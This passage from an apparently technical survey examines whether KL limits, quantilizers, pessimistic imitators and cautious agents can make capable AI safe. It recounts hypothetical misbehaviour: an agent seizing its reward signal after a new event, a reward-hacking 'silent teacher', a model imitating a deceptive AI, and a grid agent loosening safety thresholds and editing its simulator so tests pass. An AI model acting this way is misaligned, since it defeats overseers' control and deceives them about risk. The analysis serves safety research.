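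Their main theorem concerns an event E that has never happened before, such as the first day on which a stock index closes above a certain round number. Take any program on the imitator's list and build a partner for it. The partner behaves identically until E happens, and from then on it follows a policy that is nearly optimal for the proxy utility U. The partner is also a program, so it is also on the list. It is longer than the original by at most

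Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) + d

bits. Here K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, v is the value the policy has to exceed, and ξ is the probability that the Bayesian average gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for searching through policies, applying Bayes' rule and checking whether E has happened.

The partner's prior weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the original's. Until E happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of watching the person can change the ratio between them. Adding up over all the pairs, the imitator must reserve at least 2^−Δ of its belief for the possibility that the person will start maximizing U as soon as E occurs. It follows that no course of action is more than 2^Δ times likelier under the near-optimal policy than under the imitator, and the KL divergence between them is at most Δ bits, or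 about 0.69Δ nats. (The printed theorem divides Δ by log 2 instead of multiplying, which in nats gives a looser bound that is also true.)

The bound doesn't depend on the person's character. It would be the same even if the person behaved impeccably for decades, because both programs in each pair predict the same behavior up to E.

The bound doesn't depend on the length of the agent's future either. If Δ were 100 bits, the agent could use about 69 nats to depart from the imitator once and then follow the near-optimal policy for a million actions. Averaged over those actions, that is about 0.00007 nats each.

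The term K(v · ξ) can be kept small even though the probability of a long history is extremely small, because v can be any value below the optimum and so can be chosen to make the product a round number. If the history has a probability of about 2^−1,000,000,000, roughly 40 bits are enough to specify a product that puts v within a factor of two of the optimum. Another 7 bits bring it within 1 percent.

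Whether this is dangerous depends on what near-optimal policies do. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that acts in the real world and observes its reward, where the only way to keep that reward near its maximum permanently is to take control of the reward signal away from people. To prevent this, a designer has to set the KL limit below the KL divergence that the switch requires. If the limit is higher, the best policy it allows has a value above v, so a sufficiently good optimizer will find a policy the limit was meant to exclude.

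The agent doesn't need E to happen soon. It can copy the imitator until E happens, which uses none of its KL budget, and then use the whole budget.

Other measures of distance can be worse than KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues proved that if a designer limits total variation distance instead, only optimal actions become more likely than under the base policy, even when the base policy copies the person perfectly. A finite KL limit at least guarantees that anything impossible under the base policy stays impossible.

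### Why more data helps so slowly

The theorem gives a designer very little room to loosen the KL limit as demonstrations accumulate, even though more demonstrations make the imitator more accurate in familiar situations. The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the bound, and affects it only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find. Almost anything is new to an infant, for example, but an adult may need several sentences to describe something unprecedented about the past month.

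Even so, there are always simple events that haven't happened yet. "It is now step T" happens exactly once, and describing it takes only as many bits as describing the number T. For ordinary numbers that is a little more than log₂ T, so with a thousand times as much data, describing the switch takes only about 10 more bits, or 7 nats. Some very large numbers, such as 10^100, have much shorter descriptions than their neighbors. Cohen and colleagues use this fact to prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data.

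That last result doesn't limit how long the wait for the next very simple moment can be, so an agent with a finite life may never reach it. The 7-nat figure avoids this weakness because every step has a number. In practice, an agent in a rich environment will also encounter plenty of new events unrelated to the clock. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

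### The silent teacher

Solomonoff induction is very different from a neural network, so the same researchers looked for signs of the problem in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B, which was then nearly state-of-the-art. The model wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and reinforcement learning adjusted only the teacher's side. After each student reply, a separate program rated how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

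The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but could not find a weight that worked. The penalty either stopped mattering once the agent had found a high-scoring strategy or was so strong that the agent never learned anything. They replaced it with a hard budget for each conversation and trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

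The agents learned to say nothing. An empty message from the teacher tended to draw an empty reply from the student, which the rating program scored as neutral, at 0.5. Empty exchanges are short, so many of them fit into 256 tokens, and their scores add up. The 20-nat agents used many of their nats early on to establish the silence, and continuing it then took almost none. They also switched from double to single line spacing, which let them fit in even more empty exchanges. The 10-nat agents had too few nats to change the spacing and were only moderately successful at keeping the conversation empty.

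GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the more heavily optimized teacher, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | More optimized teacher judged better | More optimized teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
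| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does in only one of every 22,000 conversations (e^10 is about 22,026). The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats away from the people who wrote the data while staying within 10 nats of the model.

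The researchers also doubled the length of the conversation without changing the total divergence budget, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty messages became more common with a budget of 20 nats and stayed about as common with 10. Low divergence per token is therefore a poor measure of how far a long conversation has drifted, and they advise developers to monitor total divergence.

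The experiment did not test one step of the theory. In the theorem, the agent can switch to a near-optimal policy while diverging little from the imitator, because "maximize U" is a short instruction. In the experiment, the reward happened to favor silence, a probably optimal policy that is easy to describe without mentioning the reward. The results support the claim that an agent can adopt simple behavior that the demonstrators would not have shown while diverging little from the imitator. They don't show that a language model gives similar weight to a complicated plan whose only simple description is that it scores well. The researchers thought that both Mixtral and its training were too weak to display the full failure.

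### Quantilizers built from generative models

A density cap does better than a KL limit here because it limits how often the agent can exploit the imitator's uncertainty. Suppose the imitator assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the near-optimal course of action after E. An agent with a KL limit of 14 nats could follow that course every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chose all its future actions in a single draw could follow it at most one time in 10,000.

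That is still more often than a person who would never do it, and the designer has to know how much probability the imitator assigns to such actions. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives reasons to worry about this. A developer might ask a language model to write as a good person doing a task. The model could then write as someone who wrongly believes they are good, since that person also fits the request.

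The problem gets worse as q shrinks, because the quantilizer then favors outputs that are rarer under the model. Some of these would be harmless, such as the best idea a brilliant biologist ever had. But a model trained on human text can also write as a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant biologist, and such an AI might well produce the highest-scoring plan. The person the designer trusted would never produce this plan, which is in the distribution only because the imitator models much more than that person.

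The post concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model only to the extent that it is more powerful, so quantilizing gains little. One reply objects that quantilizers should instead be compared with systems that don't start from a generative model. They are meant to be safer than those systems when the training distribution really is safe and the task needs only mild selection. The objection seems fair, but it makes the case for quantilizers depend entirely on whether the training distribution is safe.

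Another commenter suggests training the model on its own outputs, so that the ordinary good biologist it imitates slowly improves and the designer never has to ask for an extraordinary one. This would keep q large in every round, but the cap would then apply to a model that had moved away from human behavior. The post's author replied that there could easily be a continuous path from an average human to a very dangerous model.

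### An imitator that asks for help

The problem with the Bayesian imitator is that it averages over models, so an action gets some probability if even one plausible model allows it. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an imitator that instead keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator what to do.

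For example, suppose three models of a trader remain plausible.

| | Weight | No trade | Ordinary trade | Aggressive trade | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | – |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | – |
| Model C | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | – |
| Bayesian average | – | 0.475 | 0.514 | 0.011 | 0 |
| Pessimistic imitator | – | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |

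If Model B is correct, the trader never makes the aggressive trade, but an imitator using the Bayesian average makes it 1.1 percent of the time. The pessimistic imitator never makes it unassisted, but it asks the trader for help 20 percent of the time and follows the trader's answer.

This repairs the link to the person. As long as the true model is in the plausible set, the minimum can't be higher than the true probability, so for any agent P

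P(a)/person(a) ≤ P(a)/imitator(a)

Taking logarithms and averaging over P gives KL(P‖person) ≤ KL(P‖imitator). Any upper limit on KL divergence from the imitator therefore also holds for divergence from the person, which is why Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2024 that designers use such an imitator as the base policy. The inequality before taking logarithms also restores the density cap's guarantee with respect to the person. As in Taylor's theorem, a quantilizer built on the pessimistic imitator has an expected hidden cost of at most 1/q times the person's own.

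An agent of this kind sometimes has to decline to act. In the extreme case, the plausible models disagree so much that every action has a minimum probability of zero, and no policy is within any finite distance of the imitator. A quantilizer would need to ask for help only when the minimum probabilities add up to less than q. But it would then see fewer demonstrations than the imitator, and the theorems about how quickly the imitator learns would not cover it.

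#### The price in questions

A parameter α controls how often the imitator asks. The plausible set contains every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models in the set, which makes the imitator safer but also makes it ask more often. The chance that the true model ever drops out of the set is at most α/w, where w is the true model's prior weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in 100 million, that chance is at most 1 percent.

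Cohen and colleagues proved that the probability of asking fades over time. If θ is that probability at each step and there are A possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over the imitator's entire life is at most

A · (24/w + 12) / α³

Because the sum is finite, the imitator can't keep asking at any fixed rate forever. But the bound on the sum is too large to be useful in practice. With ten actions and the values of w and α above, it is about 2.4 × 10^32, which would allow the imitator to ask at least a tenth of the time for around 10^35 steps. The researchers call the bound's dependence on α and w a weakness and don't know whether a better proof could reduce it.

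In their simulation, the imitator did far better than the bound suggests. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and picks the features of restaurants for three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million equally likely models of the demonstrator. Over 32,768 steps, roughly three eighths of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average. No client left in any of 20 runs. This is encouraging, but the imitator's initial models included the true demonstrator, which had a very simple structure.

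An event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout also stays unlikely with the imitator, provided that the true model stays in the plausible set and the environment responds only to the action and not to who chose it. The limit on the event's probability under the imitator shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of its probability under the demonstrator, so it is weak in much the same way as a KL limit.

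All of these results require the true demonstrator to be one of the models on the list, which is unrealistic when the demonstrator is a human and the models are a finite set of neural networks. Setting α also requires an estimate of w, and nobody has a general method for estimating it. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that they knew of no practical way to approximate the pessimistic imitator. They thought that training several networks and taking the minimum of their predictions might be a start, but they would not endorse this where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the networks cover all the plausible models.

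### Pessimism about the world

A pessimistic imitator can't do better than its demonstrator on its own. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had already applied pessimism to an agent that pursues reward, making it pessimistic about its environment instead of a demonstrator. The agent collects the most likely models of its environment until their combined probability reaches, say, 95 percent, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. Such an agent would never explore, so it sometimes lets a mentor act, mostly when the mentor seems likely to earn more reward.

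Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of calling on the mentor goes to zero. Their safety theorem covers any event that a program can recognize within a limit fixed in advance. If the agent is pessimistic enough, then with probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, it will never be the first to cause that event. The designer doesn't have to know which events are dangerous. These results are asymptotic and don't bound how long the agent takes to catch up with its mentor.

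### The Golden Handcuffs agent

The Golden Handcuffs agent, a 2026 design, makes an ordinary reward maximizer similarly cautious by changing its beliefs about rewards. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers it possible to receive −L, where L is a large number. An agent that has been earning good rewards therefore sees a large risk in trying anything new.

The agent normally takes the action with the highest expected reward under its beliefs, but a mentor takes over when the best value the agent can expect falls to −1 or below. A value is a weighted average of future rewards, in which each step counts γ times as much as the one before, for some γ below 1. A value of −1 is impossible in the real environment, so the agent expects one that low only if it takes the possibility of −L seriously.

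Suppose the agent gives a probability of p to receiving −L from now on. Its expected value is then at most

(1 − p) · 1 − p · L = 1 − (L + 1) · p

which is −1 or less whenever p is at least 2/(L + 1). With L at two million, a probability of one in a million is enough to call in the mentor.

#### The safety theorem

The agent's beliefs cover every environment that a program can simulate, again with more weight on shorter programs. For each of these environments, there is another that behaves identically until some new event E happens and then pays −L forever. It is longer by about K(E) bits plus a constant, and past experience can't count against it. So if E has just happened for the first time, the agent must give a probability of at least 2^−(K(E) + C) to disaster, for some constant C. Adjusting C to absorb the factor of two, the mentor takes over whenever

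L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

The same calculation applies to an action that would bring E about. If the agent is in control, its best action has a value above −1, but an action that completed a simple new event would not. The theorem therefore guarantees that the agent never triggers E until one of its mentors has. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's result, this guarantee does not allow a small probability of failure.

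This reverses the argument that showed that the KL limit fails. An open-minded Bayesian imitator can't rule out that the person will do something terrible after a simple new event, and an optimizer exploits that doubt. An open-minded Bayesian agent avoids such an event because it can't rule out that something terrible will then happen in the world.

The theorem may still rule out the agent causing an event that has happened only once. If L is a thousand times larger than the threshold, the theorem rules this out until the event has happened several dozen times. A designer can therefore make the agent need more precedents before it treats an event as normal.

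#### The regret theorem

To learn what its mentors can do, the agent occasionally hands control to one of them, chosen at random. It does this at step t with probability t^(−1/3), and the mentor keeps control for ln(t)/(6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.9, exploration takes up at most about 23 percent of the agent's time around step one million, 3.5 percent around step one billion and half a percent around step one trillion.

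The capability theorem bounds the agent's shortfall, the amount by which the best mentor's expected value exceeds the agent's at each step. The expected sum of the squared shortfalls over the first T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3) · ln T, so the average shortfall goes to zero as T grows. Both values are calculated from the agent's current situation. If the agent had already done irreversible damage to its prospects, the mentor would start from the same damaged position and the shortfall would be small, so the safety theorem has to guard against such mistakes.

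The agent also calls on a mentor for safety only a limited number of times. The expected number is at most

L · ln(1/w) / (1 − γ)

where w is the prior weight of the true environment. With L at two million, γ at 0.9 and w at 2^−100, this is about 1.4 billion. It doesn't grow with the length of the agent's life, but each extra bit of complexity that the designer wants to guard against doubles L and therefore doubles the limit. It also multiplies one of the terms in the regret bound by eight.

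#### What the agent can and can't do

These theorems allow the agent to outperform its mentors. The regret theorem sets only a lower bound on the agent's performance, and the agent can combine familiar steps in better ways than any mentor would. But it can't reach a result that is both new and simple to describe, even if the result is good. If "the first cure for this disease" is a short enough description, a mentor has to produce the cure first. Braver or more capable mentors would loosen this restriction, but someone would then have to establish that those mentors are safe.

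The theorem also sets no general limit on the density ratio, so the agent can become much more likely than the mentors to take an action they have already taken. Suppose the mentors are the firm's traders, who choose the most profitable and most harmful of their ten plans 1 percent of the time. After a few years the plan is no longer new, and the agent may start to choose it whenever it can. The density ratio would then be 100, and the agent would do 50 times the traders' average damage. A run of 50 such days might itself count as a simple new event and bring the mentor back. The theorem protects against new kinds of harm, while a quantilizer limits the amount of harm of any kind.

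The guarantees assume that the true environment is among those the agent considers and never gives a negative reward. They also assume that the mentors never cause the bad event themselves, even when they take over in the middle of something the agent started, and that the event is simple enough for the chosen L. The agent is uncomputable, so any real version would be an approximation. It might also build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who took over afterward might be unable to stop it.

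Having a trustworthy mentor is a strong assumption, and *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies what an agent can do without one. In its model, the agent can always abstain for a reward of exactly 0, while acting gives a reward of at most 1 with no lower limit. The agent starts with a policy that works well on familiar inputs. If its inputs keep coming from one fixed distribution, it can learn when to act with an average regret that goes to zero. If every input is far from anything familiar, no method can achieve this, because the agent has no safe way to find out where acting is better than abstaining. The mentor in the Golden Handcuffs design provides that information by demonstrating what happens in places the agent would not risk exploring itself.

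### From ideal agents to trained ones

The Golden Handcuffs agent is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfectly rational reward maximizer. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* argues that such models are closer to current systems than they look, since a pretrained network is something like a black-box predictor and later training uses rewards. But the paper concedes that statements about AIXI will, at best, hold only asymptotically for real systems, so the guarantees worth transferring are those that still hold when constant factors change.

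The theorems about simple events contain unknown constants. Large constants would make the negative result on KL limits less worrying and the positive result on the Golden Handcuffs agent less useful. If d in the KL theorem were 1,000 bits for a real network, switching to a near-optimal policy could require a KL divergence of almost 700 nats, and a limit of 10 or 20 nats might easily prevent it. If C were that large for the Golden Handcuffs agent, L would have to exceed 2^1000.

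AIXI Labs, a safety organization named after the model, plans to adapt conservative agents like Cohen's to systems based on language models and test them there. Its founders believe that agents trained over long horizons converge toward some version of AIXI as they become more powerful, though they say this claim needs a more rigorous argument. A commenter on the announcement doubts that the claim describes how developers train AI. AIXI maximizes whatever reward it observes, whereas developers choose short tasks and well-protected rewards so that the reward conveys what they want. The founders expect practical versions of their agents to succeed only if alignment turns out to be easy and powerful AI takes somewhat longer to arrive.

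## Whether the theorems make the dilemma general

The bounds on quantilizers, penalized policies and imitators each cover one kind of design, so none of them can show that every bounded AI is either useless or unsafe. The broadest result comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They proved that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent that maximizes a fixed goal will perform disastrously unless the goal contains an enormous amount of information about what its designer wants.

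The theorem covers consequentialist goals, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent reached them. The researchers argue that the promise of superintelligence depends on such goals, which let a designer reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

### A definition of catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues measure true reward on a scale from −1 to 1 and define catastrophe using two baselines. One baseline, the "contemporary value", is the best average reward a policy can get when it is chosen without knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there. It achieves nothing, but it lacks the skill to do much harm.

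The "primordial value" is the average true reward when an agent with full knowledge of the environment maximizes a goal unrelated to the designer's. For example, a superintelligent robot that maximized a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. The researchers expect the primordial value to be close to zero and far below the contemporary value.

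Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the two. By this definition, an agent can cause a catastrophe just by doing clearly worse than if its designer had left things alone, even if no one dies.

### How much information a safe goal needs

Let t be the threshold and b the baseline, which is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. Let a be the attainability, meaning the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome has the highest chance. If the agent's average true reward is at least t, its goal must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

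(1/a) · [t · log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) · log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))]

The part in square brackets is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coins that land heads with probabilities t and b. With t = 0.5 and b = 0.001, it is 4.48 − 0.50, or about 3.98 bits. If a is one in a million, the goal needs about 4 million bits.

The proof is easiest to follow when every outcome is either good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0). The outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, only one of which turns out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which, so the goal has to rank a good outcome first in about half the groups. A random ranking would do this in only one group in a thousand. Raising that to half takes about 4 bits per group, and because the groups are independent, the total is about 4 million bits.

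Four million bits is only half a megabyte. A comparison between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so a designer who relied on comparisons alone would need at least 4 million of them, about 13 times as many as Aouad and colleagues collected. But the theorem allows information from any source, and the human text used to pretrain a model already contains far more than half a megabyte about what people want.

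Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind. Their main example is an agent that maintains a company's software, where an outcome is the entire future record of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe goal might have to specify millions or billions of them.

However, the part of the formula in square brackets depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. If one outcome in a thousand is good, picking out a good one takes about 10 bits, even if its full description fills a terabyte. For that part to reach a terabyte, b would have to be about 1 in 2^(1.6 × 10^13). This is conceivable if outcomes include every possible string of data, since nearly all of those are noise. But then most of the information would be used to distinguish meaningful data from noise, which language models already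 do well.

### Why independent rewards matter so much

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, which is clearly false for human preferences. If it were true, learning that one outcome is good would tell us nothing about another that differs only by a blank line in a log file.

A second theorem relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same reward, and rewards are independent across cells. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the chance that the agent could reach at least one outcome in the most attainable cell. The table still uses t = 0.5, b = 0.001 and a one-in-a-million chance that any single outcome is attainable.

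| Outcomes in each cell | Attainability of the cell | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 4 million bits |
| 1,000, independently attainable | 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 bits |
| 1 million, independently attainable | 63% | 6 bits |
| 1 million, attainable all together or not at all | 1 in a million | 4 million bits |

Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping similar outcomes is unlikely to help, but their argument assumes the last row. For a power grid, this would mean that an agent able to keep the grid running normally could also bring about any particular record of normal operation, including every sensor reading. But a capable agent can almost always produce *some* normal year and almost never a specific one. A broad cell such as "the grid carries on as before" then has an attainability near 1, and the minimum drops to a few bits.

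This removes most of the reason to think the required number of bits is impossibly large. It doesn't show that a few bits are enough, because the theorem gives only a lower bound.

The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the goal before the agent learns about its environment. The researchers suggest that an agent could instead keep learning what people want, for example by asking about outcomes it is unsure of. They leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe.

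### Goldilocks' Law

The theorem applies to agents that maximize their goal without restraint, so it is an argument for mild optimization. The same paper also shows that some limited degree of optimization does better than none, a positive result the researchers call Goldilocks' Law.

The agent starts from a uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies. It maximizes λ times its proxy reward minus the KL divergence from that distribution, so λ corresponds to 1/β in a KL penalty. For any limit on information, however small, there is a proxy within that limit and a λ above zero for which the average true reward exceeds the contemporary value. This requires only that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

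The proof uses a proxy equal to η times the true reward plus random noise, where η is a small positive number. As λ rises from zero, the average true reward initially increases at a rate of η times the average variance of true value among the starting policies. That rate is positive, so a small enough positive λ must increase the average true reward.

This proves that a good degree of optimization exists, but it doesn't show how large the gain is or how to find the right λ. If η is 0.01 and the starting policies' true values have a standard deviation of 0.1, raising λ to 1 gains only about 0.0001. The proof also uses a proxy chosen so that its errors are unrelated to true reward, which may not be the case for a designer's real proxy.

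In the example of the ten trading plans, the KL penalty and the quantilizer both obey something like Goldilocks' Law, but only the quantilizer's gain over the traders is large enough to matter. An agent with a KL penalty does best at β ≈ 126, where its true value is 3.512, compared with 3.510 for the traders. With any β below about 64, it does worse than they do. The quantilizer with the best worst-case guarantee (q = 0.4) has a true value of 5.18.

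### From the bounds to the dilemma

To get from the bounds to the safety-capability dilemma, someone has to add several premises. Written out in full, the argument might run as follows:

1. An agent that succeeds at a task with probability s, when the base distribution D succeeds with probability p, needs a density ratio of at least s/p.
2. The tasks that matter are very rare under D.
3. D can't be much better than ordinary human behavior.
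4. The limit on an agent's hidden cost rises in proportion to its largest density ratio, because the costs might lie wherever the ratio is highest.
5. An agent with a very high limit on its hidden cost is unsafe.

It would follow that an agent able to do the tasks that matter is unsafe, while an agent with a low limit on its cost can't do them. The step about s/p is a theorem, but all the others are open to dispute.

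#### Whether a high limit means harm

The word "unsafe" can mean that the agent does harm, or that nobody can prove it won't. On the second reading, the last premise is close to true by definition. The argument then shows only that closeness to D can't be the whole proof that a very useful agent is safe, and a designer could still use other evidence.

On the first reading, the argument works only if actual harm rises with the limit. The theorem about catastrophe best supports this, because it concerns the true reward an agent gets. But it applies to agents with no restraint, and it depends heavily on the independence assumption.

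The premise about where costs lie treats the world as an adversary. To see how much this matters, consider an agent that samples only from the successful actions in D. Its disaster rate is

m · r

where r is the disaster rate under D, and m is how many times more common disasters are among successes than among all actions. If r is one in a million and m is 100, the agent causes a disaster one time in 10,000, however rare success is under D.

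Assuming an adversary means assuming the largest possible m. Goodhart's law is a reason to expect m to be above 1, but not to expect it to be near its maximum.

A defender of the dilemma can reasonably reply that estimating m requires a fair number of successes to examine, and there are none if no one has ever done the task. The adversarial assumption is therefore hardest to avoid for the tasks where it weakens the guarantee most.

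#### Which tasks matter

The case for the dilemma is strongest for tasks that no human has come close to doing. If people succeed one time in a billion, the designer would need to know that they cause disasters far less often than that. Carey left open whether any important task meets the conditions under which quantilizing works. And if the world needs a pivotal act, safe but ordinary uses would not meet that need, however many there are.

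Taylor raised the same worry as an open question, asking whether an organization with superintelligent AI could use a conservative agent, such as a quantilizer, to drastically reduce existential risk, for example by shutting down rogue AI projects. Taylor thought it would help to know which capabilities this requires. The theorems can't show which ones, because they take the task as given.

The best argument against the dilemma is that most valuable work doesn't require steps that are astronomically unlikely for a human. People already do most of it successfully some of the time, so modest selection from human behavior can improve results a lot. For instance, when the score is uniformly distributed and hidden costs are small, a quantilizer's guarantee is nearly twice an imitator's. A system that performed every step of drug research as well as the best of ten human attempts could save many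 lives without ever taking an astronomically unlikely step.

This reply does need the harms from separate steps to add up, since the cost factors would otherwise multiply.

Cohen and colleagues aim for something in between. They concede that a KL limit strong enough to prevent radically inhuman behavior could also hold back a superhuman intelligence. They offer a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance", but not to "A+ performance". Such an agent would refute the dilemma as a general claim, though Yudkowsky could fairly reply that decently superhuman performance isn't pivotal. The route also depends on a pessimistic imitator that nobody yet knows how to build in practice.

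### Improving the base distribution

The premise that D can't be much better than ordinary human behavior looks easier to attack. D could be what a capable person would do after a year of thought instead of an hour. The extra thought might make success much more common, which would lower the density ratio needed.

The guarantee would then be a multiple of the harm the person would do after a year of thought. There is some reason to expect that harm to be low, because thinking longer usually doesn't change what someone cares about. But thinking longer also turns up harmful plans the person would never have thought of in an hour.

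No one has written out a year's worth of thoughts for every decision, so an imitator would have to continue far beyond its demonstrations, and small errors would compound. Even if the imitator is at most 1 percent more likely than the person to take any given step, the density ratio over 1,000 steps can reach 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. Quantilizing every step would be far worse, since even q = 0.5 allows a ratio of 2^1000. Imitating each step as exactly as possible and quantilizing once at the end is much safer, because it multiplies the ratio by 1/q only once.

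Another proposal is to quantilize repeatedly, by training a new model on a quantilizer's output and then quantilizing that model. If the proxy stays the same, two rounds with q = 0.1 are in principle equivalent to one with q = 0.01, because the top tenth of the top tenth is the top hundredth. Nine rounds with q = 0.1 allow a density ratio of a billion. Repeating saves computation, because each round needs only about ten draws per example, but the safety guarantee for a given level of performance is the same.

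The factors stop multiplying if people check for harm between rounds. After one round with q = 0.1, the trading agent chooses plan 1 a tenth of the time. Without a check, the agent would choose plan 1 every time after a second round and cause damage of 50.

Suppose instead that the firm reviews the plans after the first round, finds out what plan 1 does and forbids that plan. The remaining mixture does 1.1 of damage on average. A second round with q = 0.1 then always chooses plan 2, which earns 12 and does 2 of damage. If the firm has measured the average damage correctly, the guaranteed limit is 11 instead of 100.

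The first round makes such a check easier, because plan 1 comes up ten times as often as it did among the traders. For the same reason, the check has to happen before anyone carries out the plans.

### Measuring the costs

The adversarial assumption is needed only for costs that nobody can observe. Suppose ordinary behavior causes a loss 10 percent of the time, and the designer is willing to accept 20 percent. From those two figures alone, Taylor's theorem allows a density ratio of 2.

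*Conformal Policy Control* instead uses recorded losses to set the cap on a new policy's density ratios. The method averages losses recorded under a safe policy, giving more weight to actions that the capped policy would take more often. It includes one imaginary record with the worst possible loss and the highest possible weight, to allow for what the data might have missed. It raises the cap from a low starting point until the weighted average would exceed the designer's tolerance.

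If the largest loss is 1, this rule limits the largest density ratio R approximately by

(R + n · ℓ) / (n + R) ≤ α

where n is the number of records, ℓ is the weighted average of the recorded losses and α is the tolerance. With 10,000 records, α = 0.2 and ℓ still at 0.1, R can be as high as 1,250. The data have shown that the losses do not lie where the new policy is heading, so the designer no longer has to plan for that possibility.

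The same formula shows why rare disasters remain a problem. If the tolerance is one in a million and the records contain no losses, a ratio of 100 still requires about 100 million records.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated version of protein design, where many sequences are infeasible. Without control, over 80 percent of its proposals were soon infeasible. Controlled versions with an allowed failure rate above 60 percent sometimes ended up with slightly better designs, probably because they wasted fewer attempts. In another experiment, a system chose its own training data with an allowed failure rate of 20 percent, and in some cases it predicted more accurately than the unrestricted version. Moderate safety limits did not reduce performance in these tasks, but no one would accept failure rates this high if the failures were disasters.

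#### Falling back on a safe policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) drops the cap on density ratios. Its agent, SOOPER, begins with a cautious policy, which might come from a simulator or old data. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total would reach the safety budget, the cautious policy takes over. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, the agent may take an action with an estimated future cost of 3 but not one with an estimated future cost of 5.

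Between episodes, the agent practices in a learned model of its environment. Each practice run ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of what that policy would go on to earn. This gives the agent a reason to find better routes that never need the cautious policy.

The researchers proved that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode, including the early ones. They also proved that the agent's average shortfall compared with the best safe policy goes to zero. The cautious policy therefore sets no permanent ceiling on performance, even if the best safe policy does things that the cautious one would almost never do. (The Golden Handcuffs agent has a similar fallback, but it can't be the first to do anything simple and new.)

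In a test on a real remote-controlled race car, the agent had to get past three tires to reach a goal. It ended up earning about twice the reward of its initial policy while staying within its safety limit throughout training. The safety-capability dilemma therefore does not hold for this kind of task.

The theorems assume that the cautious policy is safe under every model the agent considers plausible. They also assume that the effects of small changes in state or action have known bounds, and that someone can reset the agent after each episode. Most importantly, the agent must be able to measure the cost. Hitting a tire is easy to measure, but damage to a market or a customer's trust is much harder.

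A measured cost can become another flawed proxy. Marklund and colleagues imagine an agent that manages an energy grid's software and is scored on the number of outages and on regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then edits the simulator so the tests still pass. Both measurements improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

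### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A possible third way out is a system that makes predictions but pursues no goal in the world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguish facts from claims, so "this drug is safe" is recorded as "the manufacturer said that this drug is safe". The system has to work out whether the claim is true as part of explaining why someone made it.

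Training rewards the predictor for matching the probabilities that the data justify, and never for what happens after it gives an answer. A separate guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer.

The safety theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of the harm too much even with the guardrail in place. That chance is at most

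C · S

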